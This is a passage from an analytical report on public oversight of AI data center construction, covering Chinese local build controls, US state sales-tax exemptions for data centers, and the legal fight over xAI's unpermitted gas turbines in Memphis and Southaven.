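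Public evidence for these controls is thin. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described the guidance as a rumor on July 8, and two weeks later the Commission qualified it with "reportedly", citing Trivium and a post on the messaging service WeChat. The Commission's source for the penalties is an online post from November 2025, so the penalties may be older than the size limits. Because the guidance is unpublished, residents and rival cities cannot cite it.

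Even if the description is accurate, the controls leave gaps. The ban on small centers applies to governments and state-owned firms, so a private company can still build one. The ban also doesn't cover a state-owned firm that buys only servers, since it isn't building a data center. The loss of grid access is a stronger tool because private builders also need electricity, but it affects only projects that need a new connection. The penalty for misreporting is useful because it punishes developers for withholding information, whatever the project's merits.

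### Signs of compliance

The evidence since July 2026 is mixed. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, found towns and counties still scrambling for projects at the end of that month. Officials in Dongguan, in Guangdong province, had just announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on an island in the small town of Shatian. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan center. Neither project necessarily breaks the rules. Jiashan is in one of the clusters the government designated in 2022. Shatian is in the wider Guangdong hub region but outside its designated cluster, which is in Shaoguan, in the north of the province. Whether Shatian qualifies depends on whether "hub" means the region or the cluster, which only the official text could settle.

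The rule about hubs also has exceptions. Xinjiang was not among the eight hubs of 2022, but it received most of the state investment that Reuters counted in the first part of 2025. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan from June, supports companies that want to help build a large computing base in Xinjiang for Chongqing's use. China Daily presents Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia as models of using wind and solar power for computing. Beijing may be content with computing centers outside the hubs when they use surplus power.

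Concentrating computing in hubs does not prevent overbuilding within them. In May 2026, Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reported that Inner Mongolia planned to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, with projects worth about 55 billion (7.46 percent) in operation. Trivium asked whether such plans would conflict with Beijing's warnings against wasteful building. By October, a single industrial zone in Ulanqab had signed projects worth over 700 billion yuan, nearly as much as the figure for the whole region in May. Either the plans are growing very quickly or many of the signed projects are only intentions. In late July, the NDRC was still promising to reduce waste, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). A State Council meeting that month told officials to balance building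 with use, according to People's Daily (2026).

Beijing can enforce its orders when it controls something the builder needs. After it ordered the use of Chinese chips, some projects stopped before construction, including one in the northwest that had planned to use Nvidia chips. The order applied to any new center with state money, and nearly all had some. Compliance was also easier to check than a utilization rate, because an inspector can read the maker's name on a chip, while a utilization rate depends on the owner's data and on how utilization is defined.

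Environmental oversight gets less attention in China than money and chips. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reports that the boom in Ulanqab has raised questions about water in a region prone to drought. Oversight of energy use is better established. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) includes data centers with more than 800 racks in the city's inspections for 2026. Because centers are selected by size rather than ownership, a city cannot avoid an inspection by having a private company build the center. A state-owned firm with a few dozen racks in another owner's building would still escape inspection.

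## US state tax exemptions for data centers

American states compete for computing mostly by giving up tax revenue, while Chinese cities mostly spend public money. In most states, a company that buys a server owes sales tax of around 6 percent of the price, but an exemption frees qualifying data centers from that tax. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 38 states with incentives specifically for data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Because the state makes no direct payment and legislators rarely vote on the amount each year, the cost can grow substantially before anyone has to defend it.

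### Why the cost is open-ended

Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks business subsidies and wants states to abolish these exemptions, traces the problem to how legislators wrote them. Its report *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) explains that companies replace servers every two to five years and that the replacements are usually exempt too. The thresholds for investment and jobs were set when data centers were much smaller, so nearly every new project meets them. When the report was written, no state limited how much one company could save or how much the state could lose in a year, and in six states the exemption had no end date.

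In Virginia, for example, a company qualifies for the tax exemption by investing $150 million and creating 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage (25 jobs in poorer areas), according to *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's auditor.

Suppose a company opens a $5 billion data center in 2027 in Loudoun County, outside Washington, where the sales tax is 6 percent. Exempt equipment made up 68 percent of what Virginia's operators invested in fiscal 2025, judging by the *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (Virginia Department of Taxation, 2026). At that share, the company buys $3.4 billion of exempt equipment and saves $204 million. It also has to keep buying equipment after it opens. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong,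 2026) reports an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low taxes on business, that a center of this size could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment. At $1 billion a year, the company saves another $60 million annually. By the end of 2035, when the exemption expires for most companies, it has saved $684 million, or nearly $14 million for each of the 50 jobs that the law required.

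Replacement servers also account for most of the exemption's cost in Washington State. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year by ending the exemption for replacement servers, but only about $25 million by ending the rest, which covers new equipment and installation.

### Texas: forecasts off by a factor of ten

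Texas lawmakers approved their data center exemption over a decade ago. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that it cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. The state comptroller underestimated this growth. LeRoy and Tarczynska point out that in February 2023 the office expected the exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, but less than two years later it raised that estimate to $1 billion. Its forecast for the next two-year budget has risen from about $180 million to $3.2 billion.

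To qualify for the Texas exemption, a project typically has to invest at least $200 million over five years and create a set number of jobs. The exemption covers the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, other equipment and electricity. It lasts 10 to 15 years, which limits how much revenue a later legislature can recover. If lawmakers repealed the exemption in 2027 but honored existing approvals, a center approved in 2026 could keep buying servers without paying the state tax until 2036 or 2041. Cities and counties still collect their own sales tax from data centers.

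Texas Senate finance committee chair Joan Huffman called the new figures "unsustainable" and plans a bill for the January 2027 session to repeal the exemption or review it closely. The Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year, so a cost that grows tenfold in two years can go without a vote even if no one is trying to avoid one.

### Virginia: from one data center to $1.9 billion a year

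Virginia created its first exemption in 2008 to attract a particular data center. To qualify, the company had to create 100 jobs at twice the local average wage, in an area with unemployment above 4.9 percent. Meanwhile, Google and Apple chose North Carolina for large projects, and in 2010 Virginia's legislature broadened the exemption, partly to compete with that state. It later let companies count their tenants' jobs toward the requirement. In 2016 it extended the exemption to 2035 and let companies investing at least $500 million count employees moved from another Virginia site as new jobs. (A 2023 law lets the very largest investors keep the exemption until 2040 or 2050.) The minimum investment rose from $75 million to $150 million, but between 2008 and 2016 the state gave up much of what it could require of companies. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) names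 competition with other states as a motive only for the 2010 change.

Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets* reports that Virginia officials in 2008 expected the exemption to cost around $1.5 million a year. Data center operators reported savings of $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2008 estimate was for an exemption covering one site, so the difference is not a fair measure of forecasting error. Virginia's recent figures are more troubling because they differ on what the exemption has already cost. One annual evaluation put the cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, and the next, using a new method, put it at $411 million. For fiscal 2024, a legislator could have received three official figures: $733 million from the state's financial report, about $1 billion from JLARC and $1.29 billion from the tax department. Part of the gap arises because the tax department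 includes local and regional tax and the financial report doesn't.

Virginia's data center exemption accounted for 53 percent of the state's spending on economic incentives over ten years, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Break Pushes Virginia Budget Talks Over Deadline* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with more conditions. Democrats controlled both chambers, and the new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, sided with the House. Spanberger and the House argued that repeal would break the state's promise and damage its reputation, according to The Franklin News-Post.

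The dispute held up the state budget for four months. On June 22, eight days before a possible shutdown, the Senate passed a compromise 23 to 16 and the House passed it 71 to 22 (WTOP, 2026). The exemption stayed, but data centers now pay a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt campus running at full power would owe about $9.6 million a year. The state expects the tax to raise $600 million a year, less than a third of what operators saved on sales tax in fiscal 2025. The tax lasts only for the two-year budget (VPM News, 2026). Senators promised to keep fighting the exemption (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*).

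The House and the governor feared losing credibility with future investors, a concern about competition that kept a majority from using a power the legislature undoubtedly had. Lobbying is another possible explanation. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, donated over $400,000 in Virginia between 2024 and 2026, according to Popular Information. Either way, the state recovered some money after the companies had built their data centers, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts. The legislature did this without breaking the state's agreements with the companies, which covered sales tax but not electricity.

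### Loudoun's gain and Richmond's loss

Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that data centers should bring Loudoun County about $1.3 billion in tax revenue in 2026, and that opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. The revenue and the cost of the exemptions fall to different governments. Virginia's counties tax buildings and computer equipment every year. The state depends on income and sales taxes, but data centers employ few people and buy their servers tax-free.

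The tax department's report puts five-year revenue from investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 at $1.72 billion for the state and $3.63 billion for local governments. Operators saved $3.23 billion in sales tax on those investments. In fiscal 2023, 74 percent of the savings came out of state revenue. If that share held, the state gave up about $2.4 billion and gained $1.7 billion, while local governments gave up about $0.9 billion and gained $3.6 billion.

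Loudoun therefore has a strong reason to defend an exemption that other Virginians mostly pay for. Counties with mature data center markets get from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of their revenue from the industry, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). At the upper end, a county's schools and police depend on revenue from the companies whose noise and zoning the county regulates.

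Local governments fare worse in states where they rely more on sales tax. Georgia's exemption also waives the local sales tax, and Good Jobs First projects that Georgia localities will lose $1.1 billion in 2026, according to AutoInformed. The localities have no say in the exemption, which makes it a form of pre-emption. In Arizona, Pima County's supervisors voted to lobby against the state's exemption, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*.

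### Whether exemptions decide location

Whether a state gains or loses depends mainly on how many data centers would have come without the exemption. Economists call the share that would not have come the "but for" percentage. Write it as b. Let F be the sales tax that the state waives on all its data centers and R the other taxes those centers bring in. On a center that would have come anyway, the state loses F for nothing. On a center that came because of the exemption, it loses nothing, since it would never have collected the tax, and it gains R. So

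net gain = bR − (1 − b)F,

and the state breaks even when b = F / (R + F).

Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data center investment would not have happened in the state without the exemption. Virginia's tax department still uses that figure and mentions that a later JLARC analysis went as high as 100 percent. Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, had little data of its own and used Virginia's 90 percent estimate. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), a University of Georgia study, used tax records on 34 data centers that had used or applied for Georgia's exemption, along with a commercial database of centers in all 50 states. Its statistical model accounted for competing exemptions in neighboring states and produced an estimate of 30 percent.

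The table applies both percentages to the two states' own figures, in billions of dollars.

| | R | F | Net gain if b = 90% | Net gain if b = 30% | Break-even b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia, state and local, fiscal 2024–25 | 5.35 | 3.23 | 4.5 | −0.7 | 38% |
| Virginia, state alone | 1.72 | 2.38 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 58% |
| Georgia, state alone, 2024 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 80% |

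Each government gains if JLARC is right and loses if the Georgia researchers are right. These calculations are rough because they leave out the cost of public services, and Virginia's model counts existing jobs as saved by the exemption, which makes the exemption look more beneficial. The official reports also use different methods. Justice and Shepherd count all the waived tax as a loss to Georgia, even for centers that the exemption attracted, and so estimate a larger loss of $417 million for 2024.

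Research on other industries favors the lower percentage. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives make the difference in 2 to 25 percent of the location decisions they reward. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist, studied a Texas program that cut school property taxes for manufacturers and other large investors. He compared when companies committed to their sites with when they applied, and estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the projects would have come to Texas anyway. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) compared counties that won a subsidized project with the runners-up. The winners gained about 1,500 jobs in the project's industry, roughly what the average company had promised, but there was no strong evidence of wider growth.

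None of these studies is about data centers, which may well respond more to taxes. A factory's biggest costs may be wages and materials, whereas a data center's biggest cost is the equipment the exemption covers. But saving 6 percent on servers is worth little in a place that can't power them. The Georgia estimate is probably the better guide to the present market, because it uses records of actual construction. However, it comes from one model of one state, and the analysis acknowledges that no model can control for everything that matters to a company.

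All these percentages estimate what would happen if one state repealed its exemption while the others kept theirs. According to the tax department's report, JLARC attributed the exemption's influence partly to growing competition between states. So the 90 percent estimate may have been right for Virginia alone and still be almost useless for predicting the effect of repeal nationwide. If every state levied the same tax, it would probably drive away much less investment than if only one did, as in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model.

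### The case for exempting servers

The best argument for these exemptions is that states shouldn't tax servers. Economists generally want a sales tax to fall on final consumption. If a bakery pays tax on its oven and customers pay tax on the bread, the state has taxed part of the bread's price twice, a problem the Tax Foundation calls tax pyramiding. The National Taxpayers Union, which advocates lower taxes, points out that 46 states either exempt all manufacturing machinery or have no sales tax, and it regards servers as production equipment too. If so, exempting servers is no more a subsidy than exempting other machinery, even though it reduces state revenue by billions of dollars.

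The case for taxing final products instead of business inputs is a good argument about tax design, but it doesn't support the exemptions that states have. It would justify exempting all servers, including those of a small web company, without conditions or a negotiated agreement. Only two states exempt data centers on those terms. The argument is also weaker in the many states that don't tax cloud services, because exempting the servers there leaves both the equipment and the service untaxed.

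JLARC credits Virginia's data center industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of the state's annual economic output, though most of this comes from construction. Cardinal News (2026) reports that the state's data center exemption ranks second-best in JLARC's comparison of Virginia's incentives. Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia's exemption adds $2.86 of economic activity per dollar of lost revenue, compared with $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. But that activity is mostly the income of businesses and workers, so the state can't use it to pay inspectors.

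Companies also value predictability. They calculate the cost of a site over 15 to 20 years, according to JLARC, so even a generous exemption is worth little to them if a legislature might cancel it next year. Industry representatives told the Georgia researchers that incentives might not "seal the deal" but that their absence can "kill the deal". The industry would benefit if lawmakers believed this, but the claim fits a market in which most states offer such incentives.

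### What auditors can see

As of April 2026, 14 states did not disclose what their data center tax breaks cost, according to a Good Jobs First study reported by States Newsroom. They include Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and North Carolina, which all have large projects. A year earlier, LeRoy and Tarczynska had counted 12. Good Jobs First argues that most of these states are violating a public accounting standard on tax abatements. Illinois isn't on the list, but in fiscal 2023 its annual report on its tax break program stopped stating the lost revenue. Good Jobs First had recorded a rise in that loss from $10 million in 2020 to $370 million.

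Some state agencies don't know how much companies save through the exemptions because the law never required companies to report it or anyone to collect it. Others withhold the figure, citing taxpayer privacy. South Carolina's revenue department argued that so few companies qualify that even a total would disclose too much. Good Jobs First replied that one statewide figure cannot expose a single company (WRHI, 2026), but if there were only two recipients, each could subtract its own savings from the total and learn the other's. This problem goes away as the industry grows. Georgia had too few companies using its exemption to publish data in 2022 but had enough by 2025.

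Most of this ignorance comes from tax secrecy and careless drafting. There is little evidence that officials hid totals to win projects. Competition between states contributes less directly, because legislators hurrying to match a neighboring state's offer have little reason to add paperwork for the companies they want to attract.

Virginia shows that a state can repair weak oversight of a data center tax exemption. In 2019, the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) said it lacked the information to estimate the exemption's full effect, and recommended that every data center using it report each year. The legislature required this in 2021. For fiscal 2025, the state received 62 reports covering jobs, wages, investment and tax savings. Companies have a strong reason to comply, since about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption. JLARC later suggested also using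 the exemption to make companies address their effects on the power grid, natural resources and neighbors. Such conditions would give the state leverage that it lacks over companies that don't receive the exemption.

Virginia's system still has weaknesses. Operators report their own figures, and no agency checks them independently. The law forbids publishing anything that could identify a business, so residents can't learn how much a local company saved. The reports also omit local incentives, so the state doesn't know the total value of what a company received. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, which collects the reports and runs the model that calculates the state's return, also recruits data centers. Outside academics have reviewed the model, but a negative return would still reflect badly on the agency.

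Virginia's new electricity tax should be easier to check, because the amount owed is based on a utility's meter readings. The revenue could also have paid for auditors or engineers, but much of it goes to other spending that the Senate wanted. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from CBPP, a Washington research group critical of the exemptions, lists reforms that states passed or considered that year. These include caps, public reporting and a ban on nondisclosure agreements for subsidized projects, but no fee on projects to pay for overseeing them.

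Even a good audit has little effect if nobody acts on it. Washington State JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2016) recommended keeping that state's tax exemption. The commission that endorsed the recommendation added that, given the competition for data centers, legislators should periodically check whether the benefits exceeded the cost. Legislators did not make their first large cut to the exemption until ten years later.

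### The retreat of 2026

In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with incentives considered legislation to scale them back or eliminate them, according to Bloomberg Tax. CBPP, using slightly different criteria, found bills to repeal or restrict the tax breaks in at least 25 states. Eight of those states passed such a bill, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies.

Arizona went further than most states. Its budget freezes the sales tax exemption for data center operators through 2029, after protests against proposed projects made data centers the main topic of the legislative session (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Illinois legislators adjourned without meaningfully addressing the issue, and less than a week later Governor JB Pritzker ordered a pause on new tax breaks (Raju 2026, *Future data center tax breaks on hold*). The governors of Ohio and Massachusetts also paused their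 programs. Governors can order these pauses faster than a legislature can act, but their successors can lift them just as quickly.

North Carolina Governor Josh Stein asked legislators to phase out all exemptions for large data centers by 2032. The budget deal they reached in July would end only the break on electricity bills, worth about $20 million a year, and keep at least two others, according to *North Carolina budget deal* (Skibell, 2026). The industry had warned that repeal would signal to investors that the state was "closed for business". The same fear of losing investment had led Virginia to loosen its rules in 2010 to catch up with North Carolina, and in 2026 it still protected most of North Carolina's exemptions.

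Washington State may go the furthest on oversight. It had already ended its exemption for replacement servers, and in late 2026 Governor Bob Ferguson proposed abolishing the rest. Robinson reports that the plan would also ban state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, and would require operators to disclose their water and energy use and pay for the power they need. The legislature has not yet voted on it. One Republican senator called the plan a "flashy neon sign" telling businesses to stay away, while a coalition of over 100 organizations considered it too weak and demanded a moratorium.

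Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) attributes the change in attitudes toward the exemptions to energy costs, strained budgets, public opposition and shifts in corporate strategy. The details suggest voters mattered more than budgets in most places. North Carolina's cut is worth less than a tenth of a percent of a $34 billion budget, and Washington's proposal would raise about as little. Maine has very few data centers. If money had been the main reason, the states losing the most revenue should have made the deepest cuts, but Virginia kept its exemption and Texas, with no regular session that year, had not yet voted. Virginia is the case where the budget clearly drove the dispute, and the result there was a new tax instead of a repeal.

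There is little sign that states cut their exemptions because rivals had. Most legislatures meet in the same few months, so they had little time to react to each other, and opponents of the cuts kept warning about competition. But cutting at the same time may have reduced each state's risk of losing projects to the others. Some companies also seem to value local goodwill more than they used to. Microsoft declined local tax breaks for a project in St. Joseph County, Indiana, in early 2026, according to Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*.

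### Disarming together

States could also agree to stop offering incentives. The best-known attempt was in Kansas City, which straddles the border between Kansas and Missouri. For years each state paid companies to move a few miches across the line. A local charity, the Hall Family Foundation, estimated that the states gave up over $300 million in about a decade to move some 12,000 jobs, with most of the moves in one direction offset by moves in the other. In 2019 Missouri passed a law against such incentives on condition that Kansas do the same, and Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas responded with an executive order. The agreement covered only state incentives for moving existing jobs within the border counties, so companies that created new jobs could still get them.

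Five years later, Kansas and Missouri were bidding against each other again. In 2024 Kansas legislators authorized bonds for up to 70 percent of the cost of new stadiums to try to attract Kansas City's football and baseball teams from Missouri. Missouri made a counteroffer in 2025, and that December the football team, the Chiefs, announced a move to Kansas. The truce did not cover the programs used for the stadium offers, so neither state violated it.

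The Kansas City truce suggests that states can stop bidding against each other when the losses are obvious and only two governments have to agree. Ending data center exemptions this way would be much harder, because dozens of states would have to join and the companies are mostly building new sites, which the truce left open to bidding. Cheating would also be hard to spot, since a state could keep its sales tax on servers and offer cheap power or a property tax break instead, and 14 states currently don't disclose how much revenue they give up.

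The federal government could discourage states from competing through tax incentives, roughly as the European Commission restrains subsidies by EU member states. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, proposed a federal tax equal to 100 percent of any incentive that a state or local government gives a data center, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). If Virginia waived $60 million of sales tax, the company would owe the federal government $60 million, so the exemption would only move revenue from Virginia to the federal treasury. No state would have a reason to offer the exemption, whatever its neighbors did. But the federal government would have to learn what each incentive was worth, and many states can't yet say what their own are worth.

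## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The AI company xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok, built its first two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and needed electricity sooner than the grid could deliver it. It brought in gas turbines on trailers, first in Memphis and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators in both places decided that turbines like these needed no air permit. Unlike a tax exemption, that decision cost the public no revenue, but the regulators gave up most of their control over what the turbines emitted. (SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and some news reports now call it SpaceXAI.)

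### Memphis: turbines first, permit later

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association that recruits companies to the area, led the talks with xAI and announced the project in June 2024. Several city council members complained that nobody had told them earlier. xAI turned an empty factory into a data center called Colossus, next to Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood.

Within a few months, residents discovered that 35 unpermitted gas turbines were powering the site, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is a party to the dispute, but its account of events in Mississippi relies heavily on the state regulator's emails, which its lawyers got through public records requests. Residents held town halls and wrote hundreds of letters and comments, but the turbines kept running.

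In January 2025, an xAI affiliate applied to the Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits in Memphis, for a permit covering 15 turbines. On June 17, the NAACP threatened to sue, and the county issued the permit in July. By the end of that summer, Colossus was running on permitted turbines and on power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility.

The permit was a "synthetic minor" permit, meaning the operator accepts emission caps that keep the site below the level where stricter rules begin. It allows the 15 turbines to emit up to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The application listed formaldehyde, which causes cancer, at 9.5 tons a year, just under the federal threshold of 10.

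On the same day, though, the department sent the opponents' lawyers a second decision. According to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online guide to the case records, the department stated there in writing for the first time that "temporary" turbines of any size count as nonroad engines and need no local permit. So the county regulated 15 turbines while saying it had no authority over the kind that had powered Colossus for its first year. The NAACP and a local group appealed.

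### What the Clean Air Act requires

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the law in detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on how much ozone, nitrogen dioxide and other pollutants the outdoor air may contain.
2. Each state writes a plan for meeting those limits. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it.
3. Under Mississippi's plan, anyone who builds a new stationary source of pollution, even a small one, needs a permit first. The plan lists fifteen exemptions, including recreational heaters and "mobile sources". Temporary equipment is not on the list.
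4. A plant like this one that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a stricter permit. The applicant has to model the effect on local air, the public can comment, and the plant must use the best available control technology, meaning the largest reduction that the regulator considers achievable once it has weighed the cost.
5. A plant that could emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde, must also meet separate federal limits.

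The dispute is mostly about whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source. Federal rules for turbines define one as stationary unless it propels itself or is meant to move while it works, and the definition explicitly includes turbines mounted on vehicles. A generator parked on a flatbed trailer for ten months is therefore stationary, unlike a jet engine on a plane. In early 2026 the EPA also wrote, in a passage the NAACP quotes, that it had historically regulated even portable turbines "as stationary sources" and not as nonroad engines, which undercuts the Shelby County decision.

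Mississippi's reading has some support, because the state's plan exempts mobile sources without defining them. According to DeSoto County News, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told reporters that a temporary source, then defined as one in use for under twelve months, falls outside the federal rules on "mobile" turbines. But the department has a separate rule on permits for temporary sources, which would be odd if such sources didn't need permits.

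### Across the state line

xAI bought the site for its second data center, Colossus 2, in March 2025. It is in Whitehaven, a part of Memphis close to the Mississippi border. In May, the city's utility said it had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts of grid power for the site but had received no final request. In July, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former gas power plant in Southaven.

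xAI planned a permanent gas plant there of 1.2 gigawatts and accepted that it would need a permit. It wanted to run portable turbines in the meantime, and on July 25 it emailed the Mississippi regulator to say that it believed the law allowed this. The regulator agreed four days later, on condition that each turbine stay on its trailer and remain at the site for less than twelve months. Citing the county's existing air problems, it also "implored" xAI to keep emissions down. With a permit, it could have set a limit instead. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

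Published turbine counts differ mainly because xAI kept adding units. The early counts come from emails and photographs in the NAACP's complaint. Later counts come from a June 12 court filing, cited in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*; a letter by Meyer (2026), one of the NAACP's lawyers and litigation director of the Southern Environmental Law Center; and a newspaper report by Lin (2026), *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*.

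| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 18, 2025 | 3 on site | xAI's consultant, in an email to the state |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 on site, at least 9 running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 on site | Aerial photographs |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57, with two more planned | Court filing of June 12 |
| June 17, 2026 | 59 | Meyer |
| October 21, 2026 | 69 | Lin |

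The press also reports a figure of 41 turbines, which refers to the permanent plant that Mississippi permitted in March 2026, according to Gizmodo. The last count in the table may include turbines that xAI has removed. xAI told a court on October 12 that it had already shut down and removed nearly a dozen, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

### How much pollution

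The NAACP alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for the stricter permit. They could also emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde and 180 tons of fine particles. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. (Earthjustice is an environmental law group that also represents the NAACP.)

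Thirteen of the 27 turbines would emit most of the nitrogen oxides. The other 14 are the same model as those in Memphis and have selective catalytic reduction, which passes the exhaust over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. xAI's consultant told the state that these emit 2 parts per million. The 13 without catalysts are mostly larger units that rely on water injection and emit 25 parts per million. If the 14 smaller turbines each emit what the Memphis permit allows, about 6 tons, they account for roughly 80 tons in total, and the other 13 account for about 1,600 tons, or 95 percent of the alleged total. If a permit had required the best available technology, those 13 would probably have catalysts too. The Tennessee Valley Authority has proposed catalysts for six turbines of a similar type at its own plant a few miles north.

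The 1,700 tons is what the turbines could emit if they ran at full power all year, which is how the law measures a source. The NAACP compares it with the 743 tons listed in the EPA's 2020 inventory for a chemical plant, the area's largest industrial emitter. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the plant's figure is for actual emissions, and only about half of xAI's turbines were visibly running in aerial photographs from October 2025. But xAI has since more than doubled the number of turbines. The plaintiffs now allege over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

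xAI replies that the EPA has formally designated the area as meeting federal standards, and that monitoring data and expert modeling show the turbines have not caused violations. The NAACP replies that recent monitor readings for ozone are above the federal limit. These statements are compatible, since a designation is a formal decision that can lag behind the readings. In any case, the duty to get the stricter permit depends on how much a plant could emit, not on whether it has already pushed the county over a limit.

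### What the regulators knew and what they could do

xAI's email of July 2025 did not say how many turbines it would bring, which models, or what they would emit. Neither of the conditions in the state's reply capped the number or made xAI report each new unit. So it seems correct that Mississippi did not require notice of added turbines, but its officials did keep asking. They wrote to xAI's consultant in August, September and October, and the consultant described a plan that grew from 16 turbines to 17 and then 18. In December the consultant told them about nine more a week before the deadline for bringing them in.

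The state therefore had decent information about the number of turbines but much worse information about their exhaust. The consultant first put the capacity of the 18 turbines at 400.5 megawatts and later at 354. Without a permit, xAI had no duty to monitor emissions, so no public record can confirm the rates it reported. The NAACP's evidence that the turbines were running came from a thermal camera on a plane rather than a state inspection report. Residents knew the least because, according to the NAACP, neither xAI nor the state announced the turbines or asked for comments.

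For the permanent plant, the same department went through the full permitting process. It published a draft permit in January 2026, held a public hearing in February, and issued the permit in March, about eight months after xAI applied and three weeks after the comment period ended. The NAACP called this rubber-stamping and said that internal documents showed "immense pressure" to approve quickly. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) has announced an appeal. Whatever its quality, the review shows that the department had the staff and the legal procedure to process a permit for a large gas plant. The department also bases its defense of the exemption on its reading of the law, not on a shortage of engineers.

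The department had little leverage from the start. Its main condition was the twelve-month limit, and when that limit expired in the summer of 2026, the permanent turbines were late. Lin reports that the department let xAI keep running some of the temporary turbines for another five months. xAI points out that a state order now sets an enforceable retirement date for each turbine. The order gives the state more control than it had in 2025, but it came after most of the pollution that the exemption allowed.

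Shelby County had less information at first, since residents were the ones who found the turbines, but it ended up with a permit, a cap on emissions and a company that followed the process. Its weakest point was authority, which the county itself undermined with its decision about nonroad engines.

The EPA had all four parts of oversight capacity. It wrote the turbine rules, has engineers who understand them, received the NAACP's notice in February 2026 and can sue polluters. It did not sue xAI. In July its administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the federal effort to end the NAACP's case (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). This was a national policy, which can't be explained by a lack of capacity or by competition between states.

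### The lawsuit and the attempts to end it

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. For most violations they must give 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing the polluter in court. No notice is needed for a claim that someone built a major plant without the stricter permit such plants require. Neither the EPA nor the state had sued xAI, so the NAACP and its Mississippi branch filed their case on April 14, 2026. They asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, require pollution controls, and impose fines. On May 6 they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. By then xAI had added more turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

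On June 15 the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking the court to admit the government as a plaintiff and then dismiss the suit. It argued that the EPA is the law's main enforcer, so private plaintiffs cannot seek a remedy that the government has chosen to forgo. It also cited national security. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the court that a government version of Grok gave the military "critical support" and had played a part in attacks on Iran.

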